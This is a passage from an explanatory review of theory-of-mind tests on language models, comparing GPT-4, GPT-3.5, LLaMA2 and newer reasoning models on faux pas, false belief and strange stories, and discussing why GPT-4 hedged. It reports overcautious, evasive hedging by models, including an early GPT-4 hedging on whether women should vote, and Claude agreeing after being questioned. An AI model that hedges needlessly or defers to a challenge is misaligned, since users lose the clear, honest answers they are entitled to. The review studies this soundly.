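An average near zero is ambiguous because fifteen answers of "unsure" give 0, but so do six of "knew", six of "didn't know" and three of "unsure". The researchers therefore compared the counts of each answer using chi-square tests, which measure how far the counts in two versions differ from those expected if the remark made no difference. They compared the faux pas and knowledge-implied versions with the neutral one, for people and for each model, and applied the Holm correction to the eight tests.

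### How the answers shifted

Chi-square grows with the number of answers, and people gave about 300 per version while each model gave 90. The table therefore also gives an effect size, calculated by dividing chi-square by the number of answers and taking the square root. An effect size of 0 means the two versions received the same mix of answers, and 1 means their answers did not overlap.

| Respondent | Faux pas against neutral | Size | Knowledge-implied against neutral | Size |
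|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | χ² = 56.2, P < 0.001 | 0.30 | χ² = 143, P < 0.001 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | χ² = 109, P < 0.001 | 0.78 | χ² = 18.1, P < 0.001 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | χ² = 8.44, P = 0.007 | 0.22 | χ² = 21.5, P < 0.001 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA2 | χ² = 20.2, P < 0.001 | 0.33 | χ² = 1.80, P = 0.180 | 0.10 |

Strachan and colleagues report that people, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all chose "didn't know" more often when the remark implied ignorance and "knew" more often when it implied knowledge. A model that always gave the same answer could not have done this, so GPT-4's perfect score on the earlier likelihood test was probably not just due to a habit of attributing ignorance.

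The published numbers contain further evidence against such a habit. GPT-4's answers to the faux pas and neutral versions differed so much that at least two-thirds of its definite answers to the neutral version, where the remark gave no clue to what the speaker knew, must have been "knew".

GPT-4's shift in the other direction is less clear. Its "unsure" answers fell from 42 in the neutral version to 17 in the knowledge-implied one, a drop that accounts for 10.6 of the chi-square of 18.1. Among the other answers, the balance between "knew" and "didn't know" does not differ significantly between the two versions (χ² ≈ 2.4, P ≈ 0.12). The remark implying knowledge clearly made GPT-4 choose an answer more often. There is much less evidence that it changed the balance between the two answers, partly because GPT-4 already chose "knew" more often than "didn't know" in the neutral version.

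### Why LLaMA2 scored so well on the original test

LLaMA2 chose "didn't know" more often after an insult than after a neutral remark, but it did not reliably distinguish neutral remarks from those implying that the speaker knew. For example, asking Michael whether he still wrote poetry had about the same effect as asking where the bar was. The researchers concluded that LLaMA2's success on the original faux pas test may have been an illusion, because that test never required it to recognise that a speaker knew something.

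The evidence for no difference is weaker than this conclusion may suggest. A P value of 0.180 does not show that two versions had the same effect. The Bayes factor of 0.56 favours no difference by only about 1.8 to one, and statisticians usually treat anything below three to one as weak evidence. But any difference must have been fairly small. With 90 answers per version, a chi-square of 1.80 means a gap of at most ten answers, while GPT-3.5's chi-square of 21.5 means a gap of at least 20.

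LLaMA2's results also rule out the simplest did-not-know bias, which is to answer "didn't know" every time. If it had done that, its answers to the faux pas and neutral versions could not have differed. It never answered "unsure", so a chi-square of 20.2 means that it answered "knew" to at least 19 of the 90 neutral items. The researchers' abstract describes LLaMA2's high score as "possibly reflecting a bias towards attributing ignorance".

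A slightly more complicated rule would fit better: if someone says something insulting, answer that they didn't know, and otherwise ignore the remark. It would give a perfect score on the original faux pas stories, where every speaker says something hurtful out of ignorance. It would also produce LLaMA2's pattern here, a shift after insults and little or none after friendly remarks that imply knowledge. The experiment does not show that LLaMA2 follows this rule, but a model that did could outscore people on faux pas without working out what each speaker knew.

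*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a related error in another open model, Olmo2 13b. In the study's false belief stories, one character always moves the object and so must know where it is. Olmo2 13b still favoured the old location when the question was about that character. The only other model to make this error was Pythia 14m, which has roughly a thousandth as many parameters.

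Like LLaMA2, many other models respond poorly to what a character is implied to know. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models with downloadable weights on the false belief task. Only 34% were sensitive to implied knowledge, and larger models were more sensitive.

### When GPT-4 answered "unsure"

| Respondent | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge-implied |
|---|---|---|---|
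| GPT-4 | 6 of 90 (7%) | 42 of 90 (47%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| People | 11 of 303 (4%) | 28 of 303 (9%) | 0 of 298 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 was most often unsure when it had the least evidence. If Amanda only asks where the bar is, her remark gives no clue whether she recognises Michael, and "it is impossible to tell" is a reasonable answer even to a question about likelihood. GPT-4 was therefore not just repeating a stock phrase whenever it was asked about a character's mind.

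This also strengthens the earlier case against the Buridan's ass hypothesis, that GPT-4 treats the two explanations of a faux pas as equally plausible. In the neutral stories, where the explanations often are about equally plausible, GPT-4 answered "unsure" nearly half the time. It never gave that answer on the earlier likelihood test, but it probably would have sometimes if it had treated the explanations as equally plausible there too.

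But GPT-4 was also unsure about nearly one in five of the knowledge-implied items, while none of the 298 human answers expressed uncertainty. People evidently thought these remarks made the answer clear. Naming the more likely explanation requires only a slight preference, so a high threshold for committing to a conclusion should not matter much here. Either GPT-4 was less convinced than people that the speaker knew, or its caution affected even its answers about which explanation was more likely, and the counts do not show which.

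The human figures may slightly understate people's uncertainty. About 2.5% of the human answers were ambiguous, such as "yes" or "not really" in reply to a question with two options. The scorers counted affirmative answers as "knew" and negative answers as "didn't know", though some of these people may have been unsure. These answers were almost certainly too few to account for the difference between humans and GPT-4 in the neutral version.

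On the original faux pas test, GPT-3.5 nearly always answered that the story did not give enough information. On the modified test it never did, even in the neutral version, where that answer would have been reasonable. Its hedging seems to have depended on how the question was worded rather than on how much evidence the story contained.

### Whether anyone said something offensive

Respondents also had to say whether someone in the story had said something they should not have. The researchers treated this question as secondary, but it directly tested the referee's suspicion of a yes-bias, because "yes" was no longer always the right answer.

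| Respondent | "Yes" in faux pas version | "Yes" in neutral version | "Yes" in knowledge-implied version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.61% | 19.27% | 30.10% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15.47% | 27.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71.11% | 87.78% |
| LLaMA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 no longer answered "yes" by default when it was given a story. It found an offensive remark in the neutral and knowledge-implied versions about as often as people did. Both did so more often in the knowledge-implied version than in the neutral one, perhaps because some of the knowledge-implied remarks are mildly tactless. For example, Amanda's question about poetry might remind Michael of an unhappy time, and Ann's worry about dating could embarrass Jim. People answered "yes" less often than GPT-4 in the faux pas version, possibly because some of them excused a speaker who meant no harm, as several had on the original test.

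The referee was right to worry about the other two models. LLaMA2 labelled even a question about where the bar was as offensive, so its "yes" on the original faux pas stories is not evidence that it recognised an insult. Shapira and colleagues had found the same problem in a version of Google's Flan-T5. It answered the faux pas question correctly for nine of the ten faux pas stories, the best result of any model they tested, but for none of the ten control stories.

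The way the researchers presented the questions may have encouraged "yes". They gave all four questions together with the story, and the second question was what the speaker said that they should not have said. This may lead a model to assume that somebody did say something wrong. Shapira's group asked one question at a time, and ChatGPT, then running on a GPT-3.5 model, correctly answered "no" for all ten control stories. The comparison is rough because Shapira's group also used different stories and told the model to answer only "yes" or "no".

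Accepting that assumption could affect the answer to the last question. If a model has answered that Amanda said something offensive, it may explain the offence by her ignorance. This could partly explain why LLaMA2 did not move towards "knew" when the remarks implied knowledge. But GPT-3.5 also found most of those remarks offensive and still moved towards "knew", so the explanation is incomplete at best.

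### The limits of six stories

The evidence comes from six stories, all written by the research team. Fifteen answers to one story show how consistently a model responds to it, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a different story. The chi-square tests treat all 90 answers as independent, so the P values probably exaggerate how far the results would generalise. If a model always gave the same answer to one story, those 15 identical answers would make up a sixth of the data.

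The remarks also vary in how clearly they imply knowledge. Ann could hardly mention Jim's parents unless she knew that the restaurant was theirs. Matt's comment about his sweet tooth is much weaker evidence that he knows what Jane has bought him, because anyone might look forward to sweets at Christmas. In the café story, Emma quickly turns off the radio and then says she loves the song, which takes some effort to make sense of. The supplement gives the full text of these stories, but the article does not report results for each one, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-4's "unsure" answers came mostly from the stories with weaker evidence.

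More seriously, the remarks differ in tone as well as in what they imply. Speakers who do not know are insulting, and most speakers who do know are friendly. A model could answer "didn't know" after an insult, "knew" after a friendly remark on the same subject and "unsure" after a change of subject, and match GPT-4's general pattern without using any information about what the speaker knew. A fourth version with a deliberate insult would have tested this. For example, Sophie could tell Jeremy that *his* new car is the ugliest she has ever seen, which would be as rude as the original remark, but the right answer would be that she knew the car was his.

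The researchers used only the likelihood question and did not ask "Did Amanda know?", the form of question that had made GPT-4 hedge. The belief likelihood test therefore cannot show whether GPT-4 had already compared the two explanations when it answered "it is unclear" on the original test.

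## Later tests: telling GPT-4 to give one answer, and newer models

The likelihood experiments got GPT-4 to commit to an answer by changing the question. A tester can instead keep the question and tell the model beforehand to give one answer. Holl-Etten and colleagues did this in November 2023, when they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the adult version of the faux pas test. They wanted to know whether a chatbot could help autistic people make sense of awkward situations, and a list of possible explanations would not help much.

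### The adult faux pas test in two languages

In a pilot, the models had usually answered inaccurately and offered several possibilities. For the main test, the team told them to choose the single most likely answer, to be brief and precise, and to take the characters' perspective. Each model took the test ten times in English and ten times in German.

In one of the stories, Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her and has told her friend Sarah to keep it secret. While Helen is visiting, Sarah spills coffee on a new dress and says, "I was going to wear this to your party!" Six questions earn a point each:

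1. Did anyone say something they shouldn't have said, or something awkward?
2. Who said it?
3. Why was it awkward?
4. Why do you think she said it?
5. Did Sarah remember that the party was a surprise? (This is the belief question.)
6. How do you think Helen felt?

A model that gets the first question wrong scores zero for the story. Two raters scored the answers and separately noted whether each contained a word of uncertainty, such as "maybe".

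| Model and language | Average points out of 54 | Score | Answers with a word of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 49.6 | 92% | 36% |
| GPT-4, German | 49.5 | 92% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5, English | 45.2 | 84% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5, German | 43.3 | 80% | 35% |

Holl-Etten and colleagues, who did not test any people themselves, describe GPT-4 as on a par with neurotypical adults. In a 2019 study by Atherton and Cross, 59 neurotypical adults averaged 95%.

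### Why 92% is hard to compare with the earlier score

Holl-Etten and colleagues contrast their 92% with the 60% they give for GPT-4 in the study by Strachan and colleagues. But the earlier study counted only the belief question, which supplies just nine of the 54 points here, one for each story. (The test has ten faux pas stories, but the team dropped one because of missing answers.) A model that missed the belief question every time and got everything else right would score

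45 / 54 ≈ 83%

Under the earlier study's scoring, the same answers would earn zero.

GPT-4 lost an average of 4.4 points per English run. Its average score on the nine belief questions could be anywhere from 4.6 (51%), if it lost all those points there, to a perfect nine. A total of 92% is therefore compatible with anything from about half to full marks on the question GPT-4 had trouble with in the earlier study.

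GPT-4 got full marks on two stories, "Mistake" and "Present", in every run in both languages. It answered all 40 of their belief questions correctly, so it could commit to an answer. It also earned every point on the open question about why the speaker made the remark. Unlike the likelihood question, this one doesn't offer a choice of explanations, so the scores are better evidence that GPT-4 could come up with an explanation itself, though only after an instruction to take the characters' perspective.

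On two other stories, "Apartment" and "Competition", GPT-4 scored 83% in both languages. It may have missed the belief question in all ten runs, but the paper doesn't report which question it lost points on. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored about the same (49 or 50 out of 60 on each story in each language), so the cause may be a question with a debatable official answer rather than anything particular to GPT-4.

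The evidence of improvement is stronger for GPT-3.5, despite its lower total. It lost so many points on a few stories that it must have lost some on questions that weren't about beliefs. Even if it lost as many points as possible on the belief questions, it still answered at least 30% of them correctly in English and 20% in German. With the original wording in the earlier study, it answered about 10% correctly.

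It is harder to say what caused that improvement. Holl-Etten and colleagues used different stories, gave credit for correct answers that contained a word of uncertainty, and used OpenAI's programming interface in November, whereas Strachan's group had used the ChatGPT website in April. The more lenient scoring probably matters little, because GPT-4's score barely rose when Strachan's group rescored its answers more leniently. The instruction to choose one answer is a plausible cause, and the pilot supports it informally, but Holl-Etten's team did not run the full test without the instruction. Their paper also does not include the faux pas prompt. Its only example prompt comes from another test and includes a request for "a single most likely answer", with no mention of taking anyone's perspective.

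The results do not include scores for the ten control stories, so they also cannot show whether GPT-4 found a faux pas in every story it read. This gap matters more when a model is told to choose the most likely answer, because that instruction stops it from hedging but does not correct a bias toward finding a faux pas.

A second test in the same study has a similar gap. The Social Stories Questionnaire asks which line of a conversation, if any, could have upset someone. In English, GPT-4 found about nine of the ten blatant remarks but only three or four of the ten subtle ones. Its total of 63% was similar to adults' scores in an earlier study, 60% for men and 70% for women. The questionnaire also has ten harmless passages, but they don't count towards the score, so a model could label all of them upsetting without losing a point.

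### Words of uncertainty

GPT-4 used words of uncertainty more often than GPT-3.5 in both languages, although it scored higher. In Strachan's study, GPT-3.5 was the more evasive of the two on the original faux pas test. The two studies measured different behaviour. "She probably forgot" contains a word of uncertainty but still gives an answer, unlike "it is unclear whether she remembered".

A third of GPT-4's English answers on "Mistake" contained a word of uncertainty, yet it earned every available point. The instruction to give one answer may have stopped GPT-4 from withholding an answer but left it sounding just as uncertain.

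In GPT-4's English answers, seven of the nine stories each had between 19 and 21 uncertain answers over ten runs, or about two of the six answers per run. Two of the six questions ask what "you think", which makes "probably" a natural reply. If most of the uncertain answers were to those two questions, much of the hedging reflects how the questions are worded, but this is only a guess because the paper doesn't break the counts down by question.

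For comparison, Holl-Etten and colleagues cite their earlier research, in which adults and adolescents used such words in about 6% of their answers to the Story Comprehension Test, which asks why a character said or did something. GPT-4 used them in 30% of its English answers and 27% of its German ones on that test. It therefore hedged far more than people on the same kind of question, but nobody has published the human rate for the faux pas test.

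### False beliefs: what newer models get right

Many models released since 2024 are reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested the 2025 models GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude. They tested Claude both with and without its reasoning step. De Haan's bachelor thesis, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks* (2025), deals with the same question.

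All the models solved the Sally and Anne stories. All but Grok-3-mini also had a perfect score on the harder version, which asks what one character believes about another's belief. These stories are even more familiar than they were in 2023, and some models identified them in their reasoning as a classic false belief test.

The altered stories are more informative. De Haan and colleagues wrote new versions of Ullman's altered stories, in case the models had trained on the published ones. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. The table compares their results with those of Strachan and colleagues, who made the same changes to different stories.

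| Change to the story | People in 2023 | GPT-4 in 2023 | Reasoning models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | Failed | Failed | Failed, with half marks for GPT-5 |
| "On" instead of "in" | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Told character | Passed | Failed | Passed |

The newer models pass the told-character version, which had been the strongest evidence against the 2023 models, so their results on these three changes look like people's. They passed even though the story still ends with the confusing sentence that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. The evidence is limited because there was only one story for each change. The team also wrote a version of the mover story but reports no scores for it.

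De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail the other two versions because solving them requires picturing the scene. But people can picture a scene, and they failed very similar stories. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the flower on the suitcase described the story as a classic false belief task in which the key point was that Adu did not know what had happened while he was away. This fits two other explanations, the suspicion that models follow the familiar plot and the argument by Hu and colleagues that a statement about a character's ignorance looks like a hint. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that such summaries don't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

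They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. One of their examples resembles the problem with GPT-4's faux pas answers. Jake puts toys in a box, closes it, and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without its reasoning step, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys there. Claude evidently had the information it needed but did not use it correctly the first time. The follow-up question may have helped by suggesting that the first answer was wrong, since Claude's reply began by agreeing that the researchers were right to question it.

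De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 on ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories in the style of the Sally-Anne test. These results, which include questions about true beliefs, are much less flattering.

| Model | Correct when the belief is false | Correct when the belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning step) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
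| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones. The larger o1 model instead improved on true beliefs, from 37% to 49%. Still, several of these models seem to expect characters to be mistaken, like the models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested. This expectation would help them on the original faux pas stories.

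### Strange stories with fewer clues

On seven strange stories, GPT-5 made no mistakes and the other models in de Haan's study made very few. Those models lost points only on sarcasm and double bluffs, and made no mistakes on lies, pretence, jokes, white lies or misunderstandings. In the sarcasm story, a boy cleaning the kitchen opens a cabinet and a pack of flour bursts everywhere. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but concluded that the father had not yet noticed the flour, which is an unlikely but coherent reading.

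Scores this high leave little room to compare models with people, so Babarczy and colleagues made the stories harder. In one story, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks him where his army's tanks are. He tells the truth, expecting his captors not to believe him. The reduced version leaves out the sentences explaining that the captors expect him to lie. Another version keeps them and adds irrelevant details, such as the prisoner's concussion.

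GPT-4o did not do significantly worse on either version. The human participants, 30 Hungarian students with advanced English, coped with the missing clues but did significantly worse with the added details. GPT-4o's drop was not significantly different from theirs, so this doesn't establish that it is harder to distract than people. GPT-3.5 and three small open models did worse than the students overall, and the small models' scores also fell more when clues were missing.

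Babarczy and colleagues also included control stories that don't depend on anyone's thoughts, which Strachan's group had left out. GPT-4o and the students both averaged at least 1.84 points out of 2 on stories about mental states, physical events and real animals. They did noticeably worse only on stories about invented animals, where GPT-4o averaged 1.43 and the students 1.52. GPT-4o's high score on the mental-state stories therefore doesn't reflect a special strength in reasoning about minds, as it was equally good at explaining events such as an alarm going off during a burglary.

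Good results on one set of stories may not carry over to another, or even to a translation. On the seven stories of the Story Comprehension Test, Holl-Etten and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 89% in German and 64% in English, the same as adults in their earlier research. They had expected GPT-4 to do better in English because it was trained mostly on English text, and they could not explain the difference.

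### Faux pas as a multiple-choice question

Researchers have mostly tested newer models on faux pas with large multiple-choice benchmarks. The broadest, *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), has more than 8,000 questions covering 46 kinds of task, including 127 questions on faux pas. Tong, Yue and colleagues tested 22 models, up to GPT-5.1. Most scores for the group of tasks that includes faux pas fell between 80% and 95%.

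In their example, Xiao Wang tells a classmate that his mother works in the school cafeteria. Another classmate, Xiaofang, walks over and says she dislikes the cafeteria women because they look scary. The question is "Which sentence is inappropriate?", and the four options include "There are no inappropriate sentences."

A model can choose the right sentence without considering whether Xiaofang knew about Xiao Wang's mother. The official explanation doesn't mention what Xiaofang knew either, only that she offended his mother by insulting the whole group. The question in Tong and colleagues' example is closest to the first two on the original test, which GPT-4 had little trouble with in 2023. The example leaves out the belief question, which GPT-4 did have trouble with.

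The format also prevented the models from saying that the story was unclear, the behaviour that made GPT-4's results interesting, because they had to reply with the letter of one option and no explanation. A high score here cannot show whether a newer model would hedge if allowed to.

Another CogToM task does test the link between what characters perceive and what they know, which young children normally grasp. GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on it, compared with 96% on identifying hidden emotions. This is consistent with newer models' continuing trouble with transparent containers, although the ban on explanations may have lowered GPT-5.1's score.

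ToMBench, an older multiple-choice benchmark, includes false belief, hinting, strange stories and faux pas. *TimeHC-RL* (2025) reports scores on it for DeepSeek R1 and for models from the GPT-4, Claude and Qwen families. The seven models scored 86% to 91% on false belief, 80% to 97% on hinting, 76% to 89% on strange stories and 77% to 83% on faux pas. The model with the best overall average scored 80% on faux pas, lower than three of the others. Faux pas was thus still relatively hard for these models, but multiple-choice scores can't show whether caution was part of the reason.

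As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of either likelihood experiment with a newer model, or results on the full battery for any model released in 2026. Current models may answer the original question about Lisa and the curtains with a plain "no", or they may still reply that the story does not say.

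## Why GPT-4 held back: proposed causes and objections

If GPT-4 could infer that Lisa probably did not know the curtains were new, something must have kept it from answering "no". Strachan and colleagues suggested two causes, neither of which the study tested directly. First, OpenAI had trained the GPT models not to make things up, which may also have discouraged reasonable inferences. Second, GPT-4, unlike a person, has no body or social life to manage, so it has little need to settle what other people know.

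### Training against made-up facts

Passing the faux pas test means committing to an explanation without full evidence. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model trained to avoid unsupported statements may be less likely to do this. They attribute this caution to the models' "underlying architecture", but the measures they describe are part of training. Two models with the same architecture could therefore differ in how readily they commit to an explanation.

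OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that such measures existed. Its "system card", a document about the model's risks, describes two kinds of hallucination, the usual term for information a model makes up. An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world. A closed-domain hallucination is information that a model adds after being told to use only a given text, such as a fact in a summary that was not in the original article.

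To reduce closed-domain hallucinations, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce its own training data:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. It lists any hallucinations in the answer.
3. It rewrites the answer without them.
4. It checks the new answer, and repeats the process up to five times if it finds more.

OpenAI used the resulting pairs of original and corrected answers to train a reward model, which scores GPT-4's answers during post-training. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to give answers that score highly.

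This may have affected the faux pas test. The story never states that Lisa did not know about the curtains, so the training process might treat "No, she did not know" as an invention and "It is unclear from the story" as the corrected version. In the earlier calculation, the training would increase the penalty for a wrong answer, which raises the confidence GPT-4 needs before it commits to one. But OpenAI does not publish the prompts it used, and Strachan's team never told GPT-4 to use only the information in the story, so the training would have had to generalize to a situation it was not designed for.

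The system card also contains more direct evidence of hedging. OpenAI lists "hedging language within the model" among its measures against overreliance (users trusting a model too much). It reports that an early version of GPT-4 hedged excessively, and that some versions hedged even when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI trained the model further to be less evasive about harmless requests, but GPT-4 still tended to hedge. This is the best support for the explanation because OpenAI noticed the behaviour without using any theory-of-mind test, although a political question is very different from a question about a character in a story.

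### Confidence before and after post-training

OpenAI also found that post-training made GPT-4 much less calibrated on a sample of multiple-choice exam questions. Before post-training, the model was highly calibrated, meaning that its confidence closely matched its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right.

This result does not show that post-training made GPT-4 too cautious. OpenAI mentions it while warning that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong", which is the opposite problem. The measurement also concerns the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to options A to D, not the words it uses to express doubt. A model could assign a high probability to "no" and still have learned to write "it is unclear" when it can answer freely.

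Another of OpenAI's comparisons fits the explanation better. On average, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training, and OpenAI concluded that its abilities came mainly from the initial training on text. Post-training may have changed how GPT-4 answered the faux pas questions without changing what it could work out. But the exams covered subjects such as law, biology and history, and OpenAI did not make the same comparison on a theory-of-mind test.

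### The trouble with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2

If training against hallucination caused the hedging, the model in which that training worked better should hedge more. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations on OpenAI's internal tests, yet GPT-3.5 hedged more on the original faux pas test. This counts against a simple link between the training and hedging, but it does not refute the explanation, because GPT-4 may hallucinate less by reading more accurately rather than by being more cautious.

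The belief likelihood test makes the pattern harder to explain, because GPT-4 was often unsure on that test and GPT-3.5 never was. A fixed level of caution for each model cannot produce both the earlier pattern and these results. Any explanation based on training has to include how each model responds to the wording of a question.

LLaMA2-Chat was also post-trained, but it never answered "unsure" on that test either. Post-training alone therefore does not make a model reluctant to commit. If post-training made GPT-4 reluctant, the cause must be something about how OpenAI did it, and OpenAI deliberately published little about its training methods.

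### Comparing models before and after post-training

The obvious experiment is to ask the same model about Lisa and the curtains before and after post-training. The theory-of-mind referee suggested a similar but broader comparison of models that differed in size, training and whether they had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common form of post-training, people rank a model's answers and the rankings guide its further training. In the reply published by Nature Human Behaviour, the researchers agreed and added the three LLaMA2-Chat models. All three are chat models, so comparing them shows the effect of size but not of post-training.

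Another referee blamed "safety fine-tuning" for the faux pas result and considered it a problem with the ChatGPT interface rather than with GPT-4. The researchers agreed that caution caused the result. But fine-tuning changes the model rather than the ChatGPT interface, and GPT-4 still used many words expressing uncertainty when Holl-Etten's group tested it through OpenAI's API.

Van Dijk and several co-authors compared post-trained models with base models, which have had only the initial training on text. In work first published in 2023 and reported in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025), they gave 4 base models and 7 post-trained ones a set of tests that included Sally and Anne stories and strange stories. They also tested 73 children aged 7 to 10. The post-trained GPT models did best and often beat the children, while the base models mostly failed.

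Base models continue a text rather than answer questions, so the researchers gave them sentences to complete, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". When they then asked why Sally would look there, they supplied the correct location. The base models still did badly, partly because their answers often went off topic. Most of the base and post-trained models also differed in ways other than post-training. Falcon, with 7 billion parameters, was the clearest case of one model tested with and without post-training.

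Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that post-training helps because it rewards cooperative communication, which takes the listener and the context into account. Strachan and colleagues blame the same stage of training for an unhelpful answer. Both could be right, since OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for many things at once. But given van Dijk's results, we can't safely assume that GPT-4 would have answered "no" without post-training, because it might have given no usable answer.

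In a much larger comparison, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that post-training makes models less like people. For their paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, they assembled Psych-201, a collection of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They measured how much probability base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models gave to the answer each person had chosen.

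The measure is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer, so lower is better. If a person answers "no", a model that gave "no" a probability of 90% scores −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.11, and one that gave it 50% scores −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, but the average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the difference for models trained to follow instructions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

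Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' most frequent answer matched people's choices less often than the base model's did. If post-training had only made the models' answers less varied than people's, that answer should have matched at least as often, so post-training had also changed which answer the models gave most often. Something similar could have happened to GPT-4 on the faux pas test, where people nearly always gave a definite answer and GPT-4 often did not.

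The link to faux pas is indirect. The differences were largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, but the studies that Binz and colleagues added to the collection do not include a faux pas test. Many of the experiments also offered a fixed set of choices, without the option to answer that the matter was unclear. Post-training also does not have to make a model less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human answers from an earlier collection, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model even on new tasks, so the effect seems to depend on what the training rewards.

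*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites this work to explain why it starts from base models. It also cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues, in which instruction-tuned models matched human brain responses no better than base models of the same size. That is a weaker result, since it shows no benefit from post-training rather than any harm.

### Why the caution did not spread to hinting

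The theory-of-mind referee objected that if GPT-4 was too cautious to go beyond the text, it should also have failed the hinting test. The researchers' distinction between speculating and committing has some merit here, because the test question can presuppose that there is something to infer. When Rebecca tells her father that she loves dogs, asking what she really means implies that she means something more. "It is unclear" would be an odd reply to that question, but a natural one to "Did Lisa know?"

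But the hinting test also required GPT-4 to commit to an answer. To earn the point, it had to state what Rebecca meant and what she wanted her father to do, and it nearly always did. An answer that only speculated, by listing possible meanings, would not necessarily have been correct.

The irony test is a bigger problem for this distinction. The question of whether the speaker believed a remark is very close in form to the question of whether Lisa knew about the curtains, yet GPT-4 committed to an answer. It also committed on the false belief test, although the stories do not state where the character will look. In their reply to the referee, the researchers say that using theory of mind to predict what others will do requires commitment, but the false belief test requires exactly this kind of prediction.

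One possible defence is that the other tests provide stronger evidence. If a friend turns up after all the boxes are in the van, "You're always so reliable" can hardly be sincere. Lisa's rudeness about the curtains is weaker evidence. GPT-4 could then have required the same level of certainty on both tests and reached it only on irony. But this defence revives the possibility that GPT-4 was less sure than people about Lisa, rather than more cautious. GPT-4 could also have found it easier to commit to an answer on the false belief stories because their plot is familiar.

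### Thinking without having to act

In their second explanation, Strachan and colleagues argue that human thinking exists to guide action. Someone deciding whether to trust a colleague or avoid a stranger cannot wait for complete evidence, and people dislike social uncertainty enough to give something up to reduce it. Theory of mind helps them settle on a likely interpretation and act on it. GPT-4 does not have to move through an environment or choose between fight and flight, so it does not have to settle on one.

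This may help explain why people so rarely answered that a faux pas story was unclear. The participants had no practical reason to decide what Lisa knew, because she is fictional. But they could have brought a habit from everyday life, where working out why a friend was rude affects what they do next.

The lack of a body is much less convincing as an explanation of GPT-4's behaviour. LLaMA2 has no body either, yet it readily committed to answers. GPT-4 also responded differently to the original and reworded faux pas questions, though it had no body in either case. A feature shared by all the models on every question cannot explain why some of them hedged on some questions and not on others.

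Another objection comes from how language models learn. GPT-4 learned from text written largely by people, who have bodies and jump to conclusions about each other. A model that predicts such text well should pick up the habit of committing to a conclusion, even if it doesn't need to. Something would then have to suppress that habit, which again points to post-training.

An experimenter could test the embodiment explanation by giving GPT-4 a decision that depends on the answer, such as whether Jill should forgive Lisa, and then asking whether Lisa knew about the curtains. If having to act encourages commitment, GPT-4 should hedge less. The researchers did not try this, and they cite a finding that GPT models can reason accurately about what others believe but struggle to turn that reasoning into decisions, which gives little reason to expect the change to help.

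### Competence and performance

Strachan and colleagues interpret GPT-4's results as a gap between competence (what someone is able to do) and performance (what they actually do on a particular occasion). A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the language. Similarly, they argue, GPT-4 may be able to infer what Lisa knew even though its answer does not show it.

A model can also score higher than its competence warrants, as LLaMA2's high faux pas score suggests. A score alone therefore cannot establish competence or rule it out.

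The distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse any failure. The theory-of-mind referee raised this problem about the altered false belief stories, asking which of the two the researchers meant when they pointed out that people failed too. An explanation based on performance is more than an excuse only if it identifies what interfered and predicts where else it will interfere.

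If excessive caution held GPT-4 back, it should also affect questions that have nothing to do with minds. Suppose a man comes indoors shaking water from his umbrella, and someone asks GPT-4 whether it was raining. A model that is generally reluctant to go beyond the text should answer that it is unclear, because the story doesn't say. If GPT-4 answered "yes" about the rain but hedged about what Lisa knew, the problem would be more specific to reasoning about what people know. The battery contains no questions designed to test this.

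### Whether the caution was a mistake

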